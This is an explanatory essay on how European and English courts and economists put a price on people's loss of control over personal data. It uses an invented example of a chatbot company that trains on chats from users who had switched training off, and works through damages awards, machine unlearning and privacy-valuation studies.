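# How law and economics price lost control over personal data, and what that means for AI developers

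## What losing control over data means, and the ways to put a price on it

Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as an address, a medical record, or a conversation with a chatbot. Privacy laws in many countries give people some say over it, for example by letting them refuse a use or demand erasure. A person suffers a *loss of control* when a company overrides that say over who holds their data and what the holder does with it, even if no other harm follows. Often the data stays on the company's servers, and the person loses no money, doesn't become ill, and may never find out. Courts and legislatures have still had to decide what the loss is worth, partly because a company that pays nothing for ignoring one refusal has little reason to honour the next.

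In *Privacy Harms*, the American law professors Citron and Solove (2022) describe loss of control over data as being unable to make certain choices about one's data or to limit certain uses of it. They distinguish this from a broken promise. Many statutes restrict what companies may do with data regardless of what their privacy policies promise, so a person can lose control without having had any particular expectation.

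### Telling it apart from other harms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lists the harms that a data breach may cause. The text on the legal database BAILII lists loss of control separately from financial loss, identity theft and damage to reputation.

The National Law Review's *Compensation under GDPR* gives an example of loss of control alone. A store handed a customer's contract documents to the wrong person, noticed the mistake and returned them half an hour later. The customer sued over the loss of control during that time.

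In a German case, a man kept receiving advertising letters after he had objected to them. His financial loss was the cost of instructing a bailiff and a notary. He claimed loss of control separately, as *non-material damage*, the European term for harm, other than financial loss or physical injury, for which a court can award money.

Distress is what the person feels. According to heise online's *Job application data breach*, a job applicant whose confidential application details reached an outsider worried that the outsider would pass them to former or potential employers, and felt humiliated that someone else knew his salary negotiations had failed. Many people lose control of their data without feeling distress, usually because nobody has told them it happened.

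Risk of future misuse is the chance of later harm. The law firm Linklaters, in *Allegation of fear does not justify compensation* (2024), describes how unknown people obtained the names, birth dates, addresses and copies of identity cards of customers of Scalable Capital, a trading app, in 2020. The company said nobody had yet used the data for fraud.

Information harms a person's reputation only if other people see it. Citron and Solove give the example of a credit report that wrongly marks someone as a terrorist, which could prevent that person from getting a loan as well as damage their reputation.

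These harms overlap, because the bank applicant and the app customers also lost control of their data, and their worry or risk came from that loss. European courts have therefore had to ask whether loss of control is the damage or only the event that leads to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) that non-material damage includes loss of control, provided that the person proves they actually suffered it and that their own conduct was not its determining cause.

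Not everyone accepts that losing control over data is in itself a harm. In *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, the law professor Ryan Calo ties privacy harm to loss of control but divides it into the subjective harm of unwanted observation and the objective harm of someone using a person's information against them. On this account, privacy harms and privacy violations can each occur without the other. If a company quietly misuses people's data with no consequence for them, they have probably suffered a violation but not a harm, at least until they hear about it.

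Citron and Solove disagree, arguing that losing control damages people's peace of mind and their ability to manage risk. An organisation may keep data indefinitely and use it in ways nobody can foresee, while people have only a limited time to sue. This argument relies heavily on risk. The English case of *Prince Albert v Strange*, from the 1840s, gives a clearer reason to treat loss of control as a harm in itself. A court stopped a man from publishing a catalogue of etchings that the royal couple had made of their family. The pictures were neither lurid nor embarrassing, and the couple had already shown them to people they loved, but publication would have taken away their choice of who else saw them.

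Citron and Solove also answer James Cooper and Joshua Wright, two critics of American enforcement, who imagine an oven app that records how people cook and improperly shares the records. Cooper and Wright see no harm for a regulator to recognise and would leave the matter to the market or the courts. Citron and Solove reply that a market cannot discipline a practice its customers do not know about. This seems right for most uses of data inside a company, because outsiders cannot see them.

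Another objection is that control is a poor thing to protect because people can hardly exercise it. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, point out that consent notices overload people and that people lose control once a data broker has their data. They would instead define privacy as a shield against specific harms. They asked 400 college and university students about 14 possible harms from AI systems that infer personal traits to predict dropouts or pick job candidates. The students expected the use of demographic data to lead to stereotyping and discrimination, even though they considered such data only weakly private. This supports paying attention to harms, but every scenario ended in a decision about somebody, so the study doesn't test whether people mind an unauthorised use that leads to no decision.

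### What a remedy is for

A remedy can aim to compensate the victim, in which case the right sum is what the victim lost. It can aim to take away the wrongdoer's gain, even if the victim lost nothing. Or it can aim at *deterrence*, which means using the expected penalty to discourage companies from committing the wrong. The right sum for deterrence depends less on the victim's loss than on what the company stands to gain and how likely it is to get away with it.

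Citron and Solove use a slightly different list, which puts "equity" alongside compensation and deterrence. By equity they mean remedies other than compensation, such as a court order to stop. Their main complaint is that courts require proof of harm whatever the lawsuit is for. They think harm should matter only when the aim is compensation, and that when the aim is deterrence, courts should ask what amount would deter.

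Compensating victims and deterring companies can call for very different awards when the victims number in the millions. Paying a billion people a few cents each does almost nothing for any of them, yet Citron and Solove warn that the total could put a company out of business and deter others from useful work with data. Compensation can also deter too little, for instance where an insurer pays and the premium does not reflect the company's conduct. The lawyers Allnutt and Becker (2026) explain in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* that the CJEU treats damages in private GDPR claims as purely compensatory, so a court may not raise an award because the company was more at fault.

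Five ways of arriving at a price run through the law and the economics:

- A court can award money for the loss itself. Control has no shop price, so economists estimate its value from *willingness to pay* (the most a person would give to keep control) and *willingness to accept* (the least they would take to give it up).
- *Hypothetical-licence damages* equal the fee the wrongdoer would reasonably have paid for permission. English courts say "user damages" or "negotiating damages".
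- *Disgorgement* is an order to hand over the profit made from the wrong, whatever the victim lost. It usually requires *apportionment*, which means working out what part of the profit came from the data the company had no right to use.
- *Model deletion*, often called "algorithmic disgorgement", is an order to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data. The company pays by having to do without the model or build another.
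- *Statutory damages* are a sum per person or per violation that a legislature fixes in advance, payable without proof of the amount of loss. Citron and Solove trace their popularity in privacy statutes to the difficulty of working out harm that depends on future uses.

### The chatbot example

The methods are easiest to compare on the same facts. Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a setting that is supposed to keep a user's conversations out of training. Two million users switch training off, but the company trains its next model on their chats anyway. No data leaks and nobody loses money. All figures below are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

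| | Total | Per user |
|---|---|---|
| Profit the chats add over the model's lifetime | $10 million | $5 |
| Cost of licensed data with the same effect | $6 million | $3 |
| Cost of retraining the model without the chats | $40 million | $20 |
| Chance that the company is caught and held liable | 1 in 5 | |

Most of the harms that courts easily recognise are absent here. Users have no expenses to reimburse, and no outsider has seen a chat. Some users would be upset if they found out, but many never would. Users have still lost control of their data, and a promise to them was broken, because the setting gave them false information. Citron and Solove report a similar real case, in which Google tracked people despite promising to respect their "do not track" settings. The court found no harm because the plaintiffs could not show that Google had interfered with their ability to make money from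 their own data.

The two million are also some evidence against the complaint that control is unworkable. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) found that most major chatbots still did so in September 2026. A user whose chats are excluded from training has therefore usually sought out the setting, which is better evidence of a preference than a click on a consent banner.

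Two of the example's figures would be much harder to find in practice. A real company would rarely know that one batch of chats was worth $10 million, so the example assumes that the batch's share of the value has already been worked out. The one-in-five chance of detection is a guess, since undetected violations leave no record to count. That chance matters because a company that weighs expected costs treats a penalty of $S$ as a cost of $0.2 \times S$.

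### How chats enter a model, and why they are hard to take out

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine which word it is likely to produce next. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the model predicts a body of text better. Most of that text comes from the web, but it can include users' chats. Chats can also be used later in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected material. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) quotes an OpenAI policy under which a thumbs up or down allows the company to train on the entire conversation. Chatbots can also reuse chats without changing the parameters. Many store details from past chats, such as names, family members and preferences, and feed the relevant ones back into the model when the user returns.

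Personal data is easiest to remove from memory, because someone can find the record and delete it. But Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the same information may survive in search indexes, caches and other stored state.

No single parameter in a model holds a particular chat. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, tells people who ask about their personal data that models do not store text like a database, which limits the company's ability to find what relates to one individual. This is true but incomplete, because models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them, as Xu and colleagues note. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* also explains that when a user turns training off, their data remains in models already trained and in training already under way.

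Engineers call the attempt to remove data from a finished model "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, hold it to a strict standard. Let $D$ be all the training data and $F$ the part to forget. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between distributions of possible models:

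$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the altered model, $\Theta_R$ is the model trained without $F$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of each model, and $\tau$ is the tolerated gap.

Most methods called unlearning only teach the model to stop giving certain answers. Yoon and colleagues collect evidence that the supposedly forgotten material often comes back when someone rephrases the question, asks in another language, or trains the model a little further. They also point out that data can leave behind both quotable passages and a general skill. If the two million users' chats made the chatbot company's model better at conversation, the model keeps that skill even if it refuses to repeat the chats, and the company keeps earning the $10 million.

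Retraining without the chats removes their influence, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. Engineers can make it cheaper by dividing the data into shards, so that a deletion affects only one shard, but they must do this before training begins. The chatbot company did not, and starting again would cost it four times what the chats will ever earn.

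## Compensation for the loss of control itself in European and British courts

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers material or non-material damage because a company infringed the regulation can claim compensation from that company. The CJEU requires the claimant to prove an infringement, some damage, and a causal link between the two. National courts decide individual claims. They send the CJEU questions about EU law, apply its answers, and set the amount of compensation under their own country's rules.

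Claimants don't have to prove that the company was at fault. In *Urteil VI ZR 10/24* (2024), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, explained that the law presumes fault unless the company shows that it was in no way responsible. The court's rulings matter here because so many of these claims are German.

### Proving the infringement

A company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interests", which allows it to go ahead without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. A claim over AI training can fail because the company had such a ground. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from training AI on adults' public posts, partly because Meta had let users object. The European Commission has since proposed writing into the GDPR that developing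 AI can be a legitimate interest. The two million chatbot users have a stronger case than the Facebook users in Cologne, because the company trained on their chats even though they had objected.

People have difficulty finding out what data a company holds about them and what it does with it. Anyone can ask, and the CJEU confirmed in *Brillen Rottler* that a company may owe compensation for wrongly refusing to answer, even though refusing doesn't involve any use of the data.

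Some courts have also made it easier for claimants to prove their case. Many of the recent German cases concern Meta's Business Tools, software that other companies install on their websites and apps and that sends Meta data about visitors. The Oberlandesgericht (OLG) Dresden, a higher regional court that hears appeals, did not require users to prove that they had visited any website with the tools installed (*Meta Konzern zu Schadensersatz und Unterlassung verurteilt*, 2026). A similar approach would help chatbot users, who can show that they switched training off but cannot inspect the training data.

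### What counts as damage

The CJEU's first major ruling on the subject was *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings. One man was offended by the party it linked him to and claimed €1,000, although the company had not passed the guess on to anyone. The CJEU held that compensation requires damage as well as an infringement, but that national courts may not reject claims because the damage isn't serious enough.

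So the damage can be tiny but has to exist, and the later cases are about what counts as damage. In a 2024 Bulgarian case, the CJEU held that "mere" loss of control can count, even if nobody has misused the data. It relied on the GDPR's list of harms from a data breach.

*IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) concerned a job applicant whose salary negotiations were disclosed to an outsider. A court in Darmstadt awarded him €1,000, but an appeal court in Frankfurt overturned the award, reasoning that humiliation did not count as non-material damage. The Bundesgerichtshof then asked the CJEU whether annoyance, worry and fear can count as such damage or are simply part of life. The CJEU held that they can count, even though they may be part of life, if the claimant shows that the infringement caused them.

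A claimant who relies on fear of future misuse has to show that the fear is well founded. The Bundesgerichtshof held in *Urteil VI ZR 186/22* (2025) that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough for compensation. This limits what chatbot users could claim for worry that a model will reveal their chats. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so the worry isn't absurd, but a user would need some reason to think that their own chats might come out.

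In *Brillen Rottler* (2026), the CJEU also held that a person who hands over data in order to create a claim has caused the loss of control themselves, which breaks the causal link, so the person gets no compensation. A man living in Austria had signed up for the newsletter of a family-run optician in Germany. Thirteen days later he asked what data it held about him, and when it refused to answer he demanded at least €1,000. The optician pointed to reports that he did this systematically, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether he had.

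That rule is unlikely to be a problem for people who switched training off and kept using a chatbot. The same ruling may help them, since the CJEU accepted that uncertainty about whether a company has processed a person's data can be non-material damage too. Users who learn that the setting was unreliable, and who can't find out whether their chats were used to train the model, are in roughly that position. They would still have to prove that the uncertainty affected them.

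### Whether loss of control is the damage or its cause

None of this quite settles whether a person who has lost control over their data, but suffered nothing else, has suffered damage. If loss of control is itself damage, a chatbot user who never thought about it can claim compensation. If it is only a possible cause of damage, that user has no claim without a further effect, such as worry.

The Bundesgerichtshof held in the 2024 case that even a brief loss of control can be damage, without any misuse or other noticeable consequence. The case arose from a security failure at Facebook. Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people fed random telephone numbers into a feature for finding friends and matched them to profiles. In April 2021, data on about 533 million users appeared online. The claimant had made his number visible only to himself, but had left a separate setting for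 who could find him by his number on "everyone". A court in Bonn awarded him €250, and an appeal court in Cologne awarded him nothing. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back.

The court returned to the point in November 2025, in a case where a contractor had kept data about a music streaming service's users after its contract ended, and the data turned up for sale on the dark web. Allnutt and Becker recount that the court went through the arguments against its own position. Many of those arguments are about wording. In English and French, the CJEU often writes that loss of control can "cause" non-material damage, which suggests that the damage is something other than the loss of control itself.

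The Bundesgerichtshof replied that this reading, in which loss of control only causes damage, does not identify the damage itself. The CJEU has said that claimants need not prove any additional tangible consequences, so the damage would have to arise after the loss of control but before any tangible consequence, and it is hard to say what that could be. The court also noted that other CJEU rulings say loss of control can "constitute" damage, and that the GDPR lists it as an example of damage.

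The law firm Clyde & Co, in *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), rejects the German view that loss of control is itself damage. It relies on the French, Italian and Spanish versions of *Quirin Privatbank*, which all use the verb "to cause", and warns that on the German view even the most trivial incident would count as damage. It also argues that a person can't lose control of the same data repeatedly, so someone whose email address had already leaked elsewhere had no control left to lose. The Bundesgerichtshof thinks each new theft makes the loss worse, and that earlier leaks affect only the amount of compensation.

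Clyde & Co also criticises the Bundesgerichtshof for not referring the question to the CJEU. A court in Erfurt had referred it, but that request was withdrawn, as was confirmed in February 2026, so the CJEU no longer has the case. Lower German courts are free to disagree with the Bundesgerichtshof, and a court in Bremen has done so.

On the general point, the Bundesgerichtshof has the better argument, because a court can hardly compensate damage that nobody can describe. The CJEU's answer in *Brillen Rottler*, that non-material damage "encompasses" loss of control, also fits the Bundesgerichtshof's reading. But the CJEU required that the claimant actually suffered the damage, and repeated that the damage must be different from the infringement.

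This condition is easy to meet after a leak, because the infringement is poor security and the loss of control happens when outsiders get the data. Clyde & Co points out that when a company misuses data itself, the infringement and the alleged damage coincide. The chatbot company could use this argument, because training on chats against the users' wishes was both its infringement and their loss of control.

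The Business Tools rulings count against it, because there too the claimants complained of what Meta itself did with their data. The Dresden court reasoned that such processing can make people feel they are under comprehensive surveillance, and awarded compensation even to users who had suffered no psychological effects. But Meta was gathering information from across the internet, whereas the chatbot company already held the chats lawfully. Allnutt and Becker think that claimants arguably have to show that a third party accessed the data. No chatbot user could show that, so on their view the two million might fail even in Germany.

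### How courts arrive at an amount

The GDPR contains no rules for calculating compensation. The CJEU requires compensation to be full and effective, but a small award can meet that requirement if the damage is small, and sometimes an apology is enough.

German courts estimate the amount of compensation from a list of factors, which Albrecht (2026), in *OLG Schleswig*, quotes from a ruling of 11 November 2026. A judge considers how sensitive the data is and what it is normally used for, whether a limited or unlimited group of people received it, how long the loss of control lasted, and whether the person can regain it, for example by getting a web page taken down or changing a phone number.

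Some of these factors support a larger award for the chatbot users, and others a smaller one. Chats can be very sensitive, and no one can remove them from a finished model without retraining it, so the loss lasts as long as the model does. But only one company has the data, and that company already had it.

According to the law firm Loschelder (2024), the Bundesgerichtshof saw no legal objection in the Facebook case to awarding about €100 for the loss of control alone. This was guidance for a case about a phone number and some basic profile details. Clyde & Co reports that the court doubted a single-digit sum would make the right to compensation effective. That suggests a minimum somewhere above €10, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be €100 rather than €50 or €300.

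Thomas Bindl, a German citizen, registered for a conference on an EU website using the "Sign in with Facebook" button, which sent his IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet) to Meta in the United States without proper safeguards. He sued under a regulation much like the GDPR that binds the EU's own institutions. In January 2025, in *Bindl v Commission*, the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay him €400, as Reuters reported in *EU Court fines EU for breaching own data protection law* (2025). According to the digital rights group EFF, some uncertainty about what was happening to his data after the transfer was enough for compensation.

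The court did little calculation to reach the amount. According to *All the Small Things*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the claimant sought €800 for a failure to give him information and €400 for loss of control. The court awarded exactly the €400 he had asked for. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a review of the EU courts' 2025 rulings, listed the case as under appeal to the CJEU, so the award may not be final.

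The highest award, €5,000, came from a regional court in a Business Tools case in July 2025. According to its press release (Landgericht Leipzig, 2025), the court started from the value of personal data to Meta's advertising business, which brought in $115 billion of the company's $118 billion revenue in 2021. It did not question the claimant, because it expected him to describe only a vague unease and the main difficulty was that nobody could establish what Meta did with the data. Instead, it considered how the infringement would affect an average, attentive user, and it called €5,000 a minimum.

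That award was not yet final in February 2026, according to heise online's *Dresden Court*. The Dresden appeal court, whose district includes Leipzig, had just awarded four other users €1,500 each and refused permission for a further appeal. A lawyer for many of the claimants told heise online that he expected lower awards in Leipzig from then on.

Other appeal courts have also stayed below €5,000, but their awards vary widely. The lowest was €250, for loss of control through third-party tools, in the OLG München's *Endurteil v. 18.12.2025* (2025). The same panel awarded another woman €750 that month, and a different Munich panel awarded €1,500 in its *Endurteil v. 26.06.2026* (2026). In Brandenburg, one panel awarded €500 on 15 July 2026 and another awarded €2,000 three weeks later, according to Albrecht's *OLG Brandenburg* (2026). The court in Hamm awarded €750 in September, according to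 Albrecht's *OLG Hamm* (2026). The Oberlandesgericht Naumburg awarded €1,200 and €1,250 in *Schadensersatz wegen unerlaubter Datenverarbeitung durch Meta* (2026), and a court in Jena awarded €3,000, as PPC Land reported in *Thuringia's court hits Meta with €3,000 damages for tracking without consent*.

Awards differ partly because some judges look more closely at the individual claimant than others. The Schleswig court awarded €1,600 after hearing that the claimant was a doctor who used the internet for research at work and at home, and that he had held a Facebook account for as long as the GDPR had been in force. It inferred that Meta had gathered a lot of data about him, some of it sensitive. The Dresden court set its €1,500 award for a typical user. Both Munich panels and the Jena court allowed appeals to the Bundesgerichtshof, which may therefore have to decide how far above €100 awards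 for large-scale tracking should go.

For AI developers, the typical-user approach would be more worrying than individual assessment. Chatbot users who had to describe their own chats to a judge would give up some of the privacy they were suing over, and many wouldn't sue. A standard sum removes that obstacle and makes many further claims cheap to bring.

### Why a worse wrong doesn't earn a bigger award

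The Leipzig court justified its award partly by the size of Meta's profits and the seriousness of its conduct. It accepted that many more users might sue without setting out any individual harm, and thought this fitted the GDPR's aim of having private lawsuits help enforce the rules.

Two months later, the CJEU's ruling in *Quirin Privatbank* made that reasoning hard to sustain. It confirmed that awards under Article 82 are only meant to compensate, so the controller's carelessness or intent can't increase them. The Schleswig court, citing an earlier CJEU ruling, added that several infringements against the same person don't increase them either.

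The fines that regulators impose under Article 83, rather than compensation, are meant to deter violations. In setting a fine, a regulator considers whether the company acted intentionally and what it gained. If the chatbot company deliberately ignored the privacy setting to improve its model, it owes each user the same compensation as a company whose setting failed because of a software bug, and only the fine can reflect the difference.

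The rule also protects claimants. A court can't reduce an award on the grounds that the company meant well, or that the court has also ordered it to stop. The CJEU reasoned that such an order prevents future harm but doesn't compensate for harm already done.

The remaining deterrence is incidental. Companies still have to pay the awards, and many small awards can add up to a large sum. The total depends on how many people sue, and procedural rules affect that as much as the meaning of "damage" does.

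### England: phone hacking and *Lloyd v Google*

English courts have accepted that people can be compensated for losing control of private information, even if the loss causes no other harm, but have refused to extend this to personal data in general.

English courts accepted compensation for the loss of control itself in *Gulati v MGN* (2015). Journalists at Mirror Group Newspapers had listened to the voicemails of actors, a footballer and other people in the public eye, in some cases for years. The publisher argued that it should pay only for the distress it had caused. The judge disagreed and awarded eight claimants between £72,500 and £260,250 each, including money for the intrusion itself, and the Court of Appeal upheld the awards. One of the eight, the BBC executive Alan Yentob, received £85,000 although the papers had printed no stories from his messages.

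The *Gulati* claimants sued for misuse of private information, a wrong that English judges developed themselves. A claimant has to show that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. Data protection statutes cover far more, including trivial facts about a person, and in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the UK Supreme Court declined to extend the *Gulati* approach to data protection claims.

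Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, alleged that Google bypassed Safari's privacy settings on iPhones in 2011 and 2012 to track people for advertising. He sued on behalf of about 4.4 million people and suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3.3 billion in total. He offered no evidence about any individual, arguing that everyone in the group had lost control of their data and that this loss alone was enough to count as damage.

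The court rejected this because of the wording of the Data Protection Act 1998, which gave compensation to a person who suffered damage "by reason of" a contravention. The judges read this as requiring financial loss or distress that was distinct from the contravention and resulted from it. Unlawful processing could not be both the breach and the damage. (The court also refused Lloyd's alternative claim, for the fee that Google would have had to pay for permission.)

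This resembles Clyde & Co's argument about the GDPR, and it would defeat the chatbot claim, because a user whose chats the company secretly used could show the breach but no effect separate from it.

The ruling also made it harder to sue for a large group. English procedure lets one person represent others who have "the same interest" in a claim. The others don't have to sign up, so it can work rather like an *opt-out class action*, a lawsuit that covers everyone affected unless they ask to be left out. Lloyd could use this procedure only if the court didn't need to assess each person's claim individually. He could therefore claim for each person only what the least affected member of the group could claim, which was nothing, because Google might barely have tracked that person.

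The court said a representative could still ask for a ruling that the company broke the law, and individuals could then claim their own damages. But the first stage brings in no money, so few funders would pay for it.

The same problem defeated a later claim for misuse of private information, *Prismall v Google*. Andrew Prismall sued on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had passed to the AI company DeepMind for an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because some patients' records might have contained too little private information for a claim to succeed. The chatbot users would face the same objection. Some of the two million told the chatbot about their illnesses and others asked it for a pancake recipe, so a claim on behalf of all of them could rely only on facts that were true of every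 user, including those who asked for a recipe.

An individual with sensitive chats would do better to rely on *Gulati*, but they would have to persuade a judge that feeding a conversation into a training program, possibly without any human reading it, is an intrusion similar to a journalist listening to their voicemail. Yentob's award shows that publication isn't necessary, though it doesn't settle whether a machine's use of the information is enough.

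*Lloyd* concerned the 1998 Act, which Parliament has since replaced. The UK now has its own version of the GDPR, which expressly mentions non-material damage in Article 82 and keeps the EU text's list of harms that includes loss of control. The Supreme Court left open whether claimants could succeed under the new wording. English courts may take into account CJEU rulings made since the end of 2020, but aren't bound by them.

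In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), an administrator had posted police officers' pension statements to their old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that current law sets no minimum level of seriousness for claims, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. European and English law now agree on both points. It is still uncertain whether a claim in England can succeed for loss of control without fear or distress, and *Lloyd* gives companies a respectable argument that it can't.

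### Pricing the chatbot company's wrong

This example assumes that every claim succeeds at the German guide figure of €100 and that a euro equals a dollar. If all two million users claim, the company pays $200 million, which is 20 times the total profit it will make from the chats. If one user in a hundred claims, it pays $2 million and keeps $8 million of the profit.

The lawyers Horn and Schmalenberger (2025), in *Kontrollverlust über Facebook-Daten*, did the same calculation for the Facebook leak. Paying €100 to each of the six million affected users in Germany would cost €600 million.

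The company also has a four-in-five chance of paying nothing. The table shows how many users would have to claim before the expected cost, excluding legal fees, matched the $10 million profit.

| Award per user | Total if everyone claims | Total if one in a hundred claims | Share of users who must claim to cancel the expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (German guide figure) | $200 million | $2 million | 25% |
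| $1,500 (Dresden) | $3 billion | $30 million | 1.7% |
| $5,000 (Leipzig) | $10 billion | $100 million | 0.5% |

Few people sue. In February 2026 heise online reported that around ten thousand data protection suits against Meta were pending in Germany. These concern several practices, mainly the Business Tools, but even if all of them had come from the six million victims of the leak, only one victim in 600 would have sued. More than 7,000 of the claimants were clients of a single law firm and had insurance that covered legal costs, without which hardly anyone would go to court for €100.

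If one in 600 chatbot users claimed, there would be about 3,300 claims. The company would pay roughly $330,000 in total at $100 each, or $17 million at the Leipzig figure. Given the one-in-five chance of being held liable, its expected cost would be $3.3 million even at the Leipzig figure, a third of what it gains by ignoring its users' choice.

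## What people say control over their data is worth

The Bundesgerichtshof suggested €100 for a leaked phone number and some profile details, which was the judges' own estimate. Economists instead try to measure what control is worth to the people who have it, by how much they would pay to keep it or how much they would accept to give it up.

People usually demand somewhat more to give up a good than they would pay to get it, but for personal data they may demand many times more. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 to allow access to it. The second figure is 16 times the first, while studies of other goods often find a ratio of about 2. Respondents also demanded more when prompted to think of health data than when prompted to think of demographic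 data. A court that wanted to base awards on such figures would first have to decide whether to ask what people would pay or what they would demand, and which kind of data to ask about.

### How economists get a figure

The easiest method is to ask people directly, but respondents give up nothing when they answer. Tan, Sharif and colleagues point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations* that it is hard to get real valuations from hypothetical questions.

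In a choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in price and in how they treat data, and researchers infer the value of privacy from the choices. If most people prefer a $10 service that never shares their data to a $7 one that does, but would switch if the second cost $4, they value the protection at between $3 and $6. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, discuss an influential study of this type, in which Americans valued protection against errors, improper access and secondary use at between $30.49 and $44.62. They object that the method doesn't separate what people would pay for protection from what they would accept to give it up, so nobody can tell which the figure measures.

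Other researchers offer real money. *A review of approaches to the value of privacy* (Anagnostou and Lambrou, 2018) describes a Spanish study in which web users sold their data in an auction. The lowest bidder sold and received the second-lowest bid, so bidders could not raise their payment by exaggerating, and their best strategy was to bid honestly. People wanted about €25 for facts such as their age, address and economic status, but only €7 for a record of their browsing.

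Most goods can be valued by their market price, but ordinary people hardly ever sell their own data. Brokers trade records on millions of people among themselves. Anagnostou and Lambrou therefore also look at company revenue, which for Facebook was $4.23 per user in the first quarter of 2017. The Leipzig court began from a similar figure when it awarded €5,000. But revenue measures what users are worth to the company, and a person may value their control at much more or less. Some of the revenue also has little to do with personal data, because a social network earns money from its size.

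### Why people ask for more than they would pay

Acquisti and colleagues tested the gap with gift cards. On three weekend days, research assistants stopped women entering two clothing stores in a mall near Pittsburgh and offered them a card for filling in a survey. The survey was a decoy to test whether the women would take a $10 card whose purchases nobody could link to their names or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to their names.

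Every shopper therefore faced the same choice between $2 and anonymity. Some received one card and could swap it for the other, and the rest picked one. The assistants assigned shoppers to these groups at random, so if people had a settled price for anonymity, the groups should have chosen each card in similar proportions.

| What the shopper faced | Share ending up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
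| Already held the anonymous card, could swap | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, named card described first | 26.7% |
| Already held the named card, could swap | 9.7% |

About half the women who started with anonymity turned down $2 to give it up, while fewer than one in ten of those who started without it gave up $2 to get it. The difference between the two middle rows is marginally significant, but the gap between the first and last rows is very unlikely to be due to chance. The sample was small (349 women, including a group used to check that participants understood the task) and the stakes were low, so the experiment is better evidence that the starting point matters than of how much anonymity is worth.

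The researchers explain the gap by loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. People who already have privacy experience selling it as a loss, while those who lack it experience paying for it as a loss. Wealth could also contribute to the gap, since richer people may value privacy more, but this effect should be trivial for a sum like $2.

The marketing professor Shane Frederick suggested that dignity helps explain why people ask more to give up privacy than they would pay to get it. Sellers may name a high price to show that their dignity isn't for sale, and buyers may name a low one because they won't accept having to buy privacy at all. This fits the two million chatbot users, who had already switched training off and might well give a low or angry answer if asked what they would pay to have the setting work.

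Uncertainty may add to the gap. Anagnostou and Lambrou compare paying for privacy to insuring a house, where what an owner pays depends on the chance of a fire as well as the value of the house. Someone might mind a company training on their chats as much as losing $15, but think there is only a one-in-ten chance that it will. They would sensibly pay no more than about $1.50 to prevent it.

These explanations support measuring loss by willingness to accept wherever the law lets people control their data, because a company that ignores a refusal takes something the person already has. Willingness to pay would suit a legal system in which companies could use the data freely unless someone paid them to stop. However, willingness to accept has no upper limit. A respondent who would never sell can name any sum, so survey figures need checking against real offers.

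### Separating the wish for control from the fear of consequences

People may protect data because they dislike others having it, or because they expect someone to use it against them. Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, calls the first an intrinsic preference and the second an instrumental one. Only the intrinsic preference corresponds to loss of control with no further harm, so Lin's experiment is unusually relevant to the law.

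Lin writes the decision to share as a simple condition. A person $i$ shares a piece of data if

$$P - c_i - \Delta T_i > 0$$

where $P$ is the payment, $c_i$ is the person's intrinsic dislike of sharing, and $\Delta T_i$ is what they expect to lose because of what the data reveals. A careful driver whose insurer would lower the premium has a negative $\Delta T_i$, and may share even without a payment.

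To separate the terms, Lin first had participants complete a market research survey with questions about their income, age, children and other personal matters. They learned only afterwards that a smartwatch maker wanted the answers. In one group, each answer a participant shared raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point, whatever the answer was, so refusals reflected $c_i$ alone. In the other group, the payment also depended on whether the answers made the participant look like a likely customer. Lin measured the instrumental part by the difference between the groups.

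The final sample had 2,583 people. Without payment, half shared their gender but only 29% shared the number of children they had. A payment worth about 33 cents per answer raised sharing by roughly 20 percentage points. The average intrinsic value ranged from $0.14 to $2.37 per answer, depending on the question.

These averages are small, but people varied widely. Participants at the 95th percentile wanted between $2.19 and $5.08 per answer. Lin estimates that a company would have to pay as much as $29.72 per person for full profiles that represented everyone, including the people most reluctant to share. The true figures would be higher if people on survey panels are less protective of their data than the public. However, the prize was a lottery, so some cautious participants may have refused because they disliked the gamble, which would make the estimates too high.

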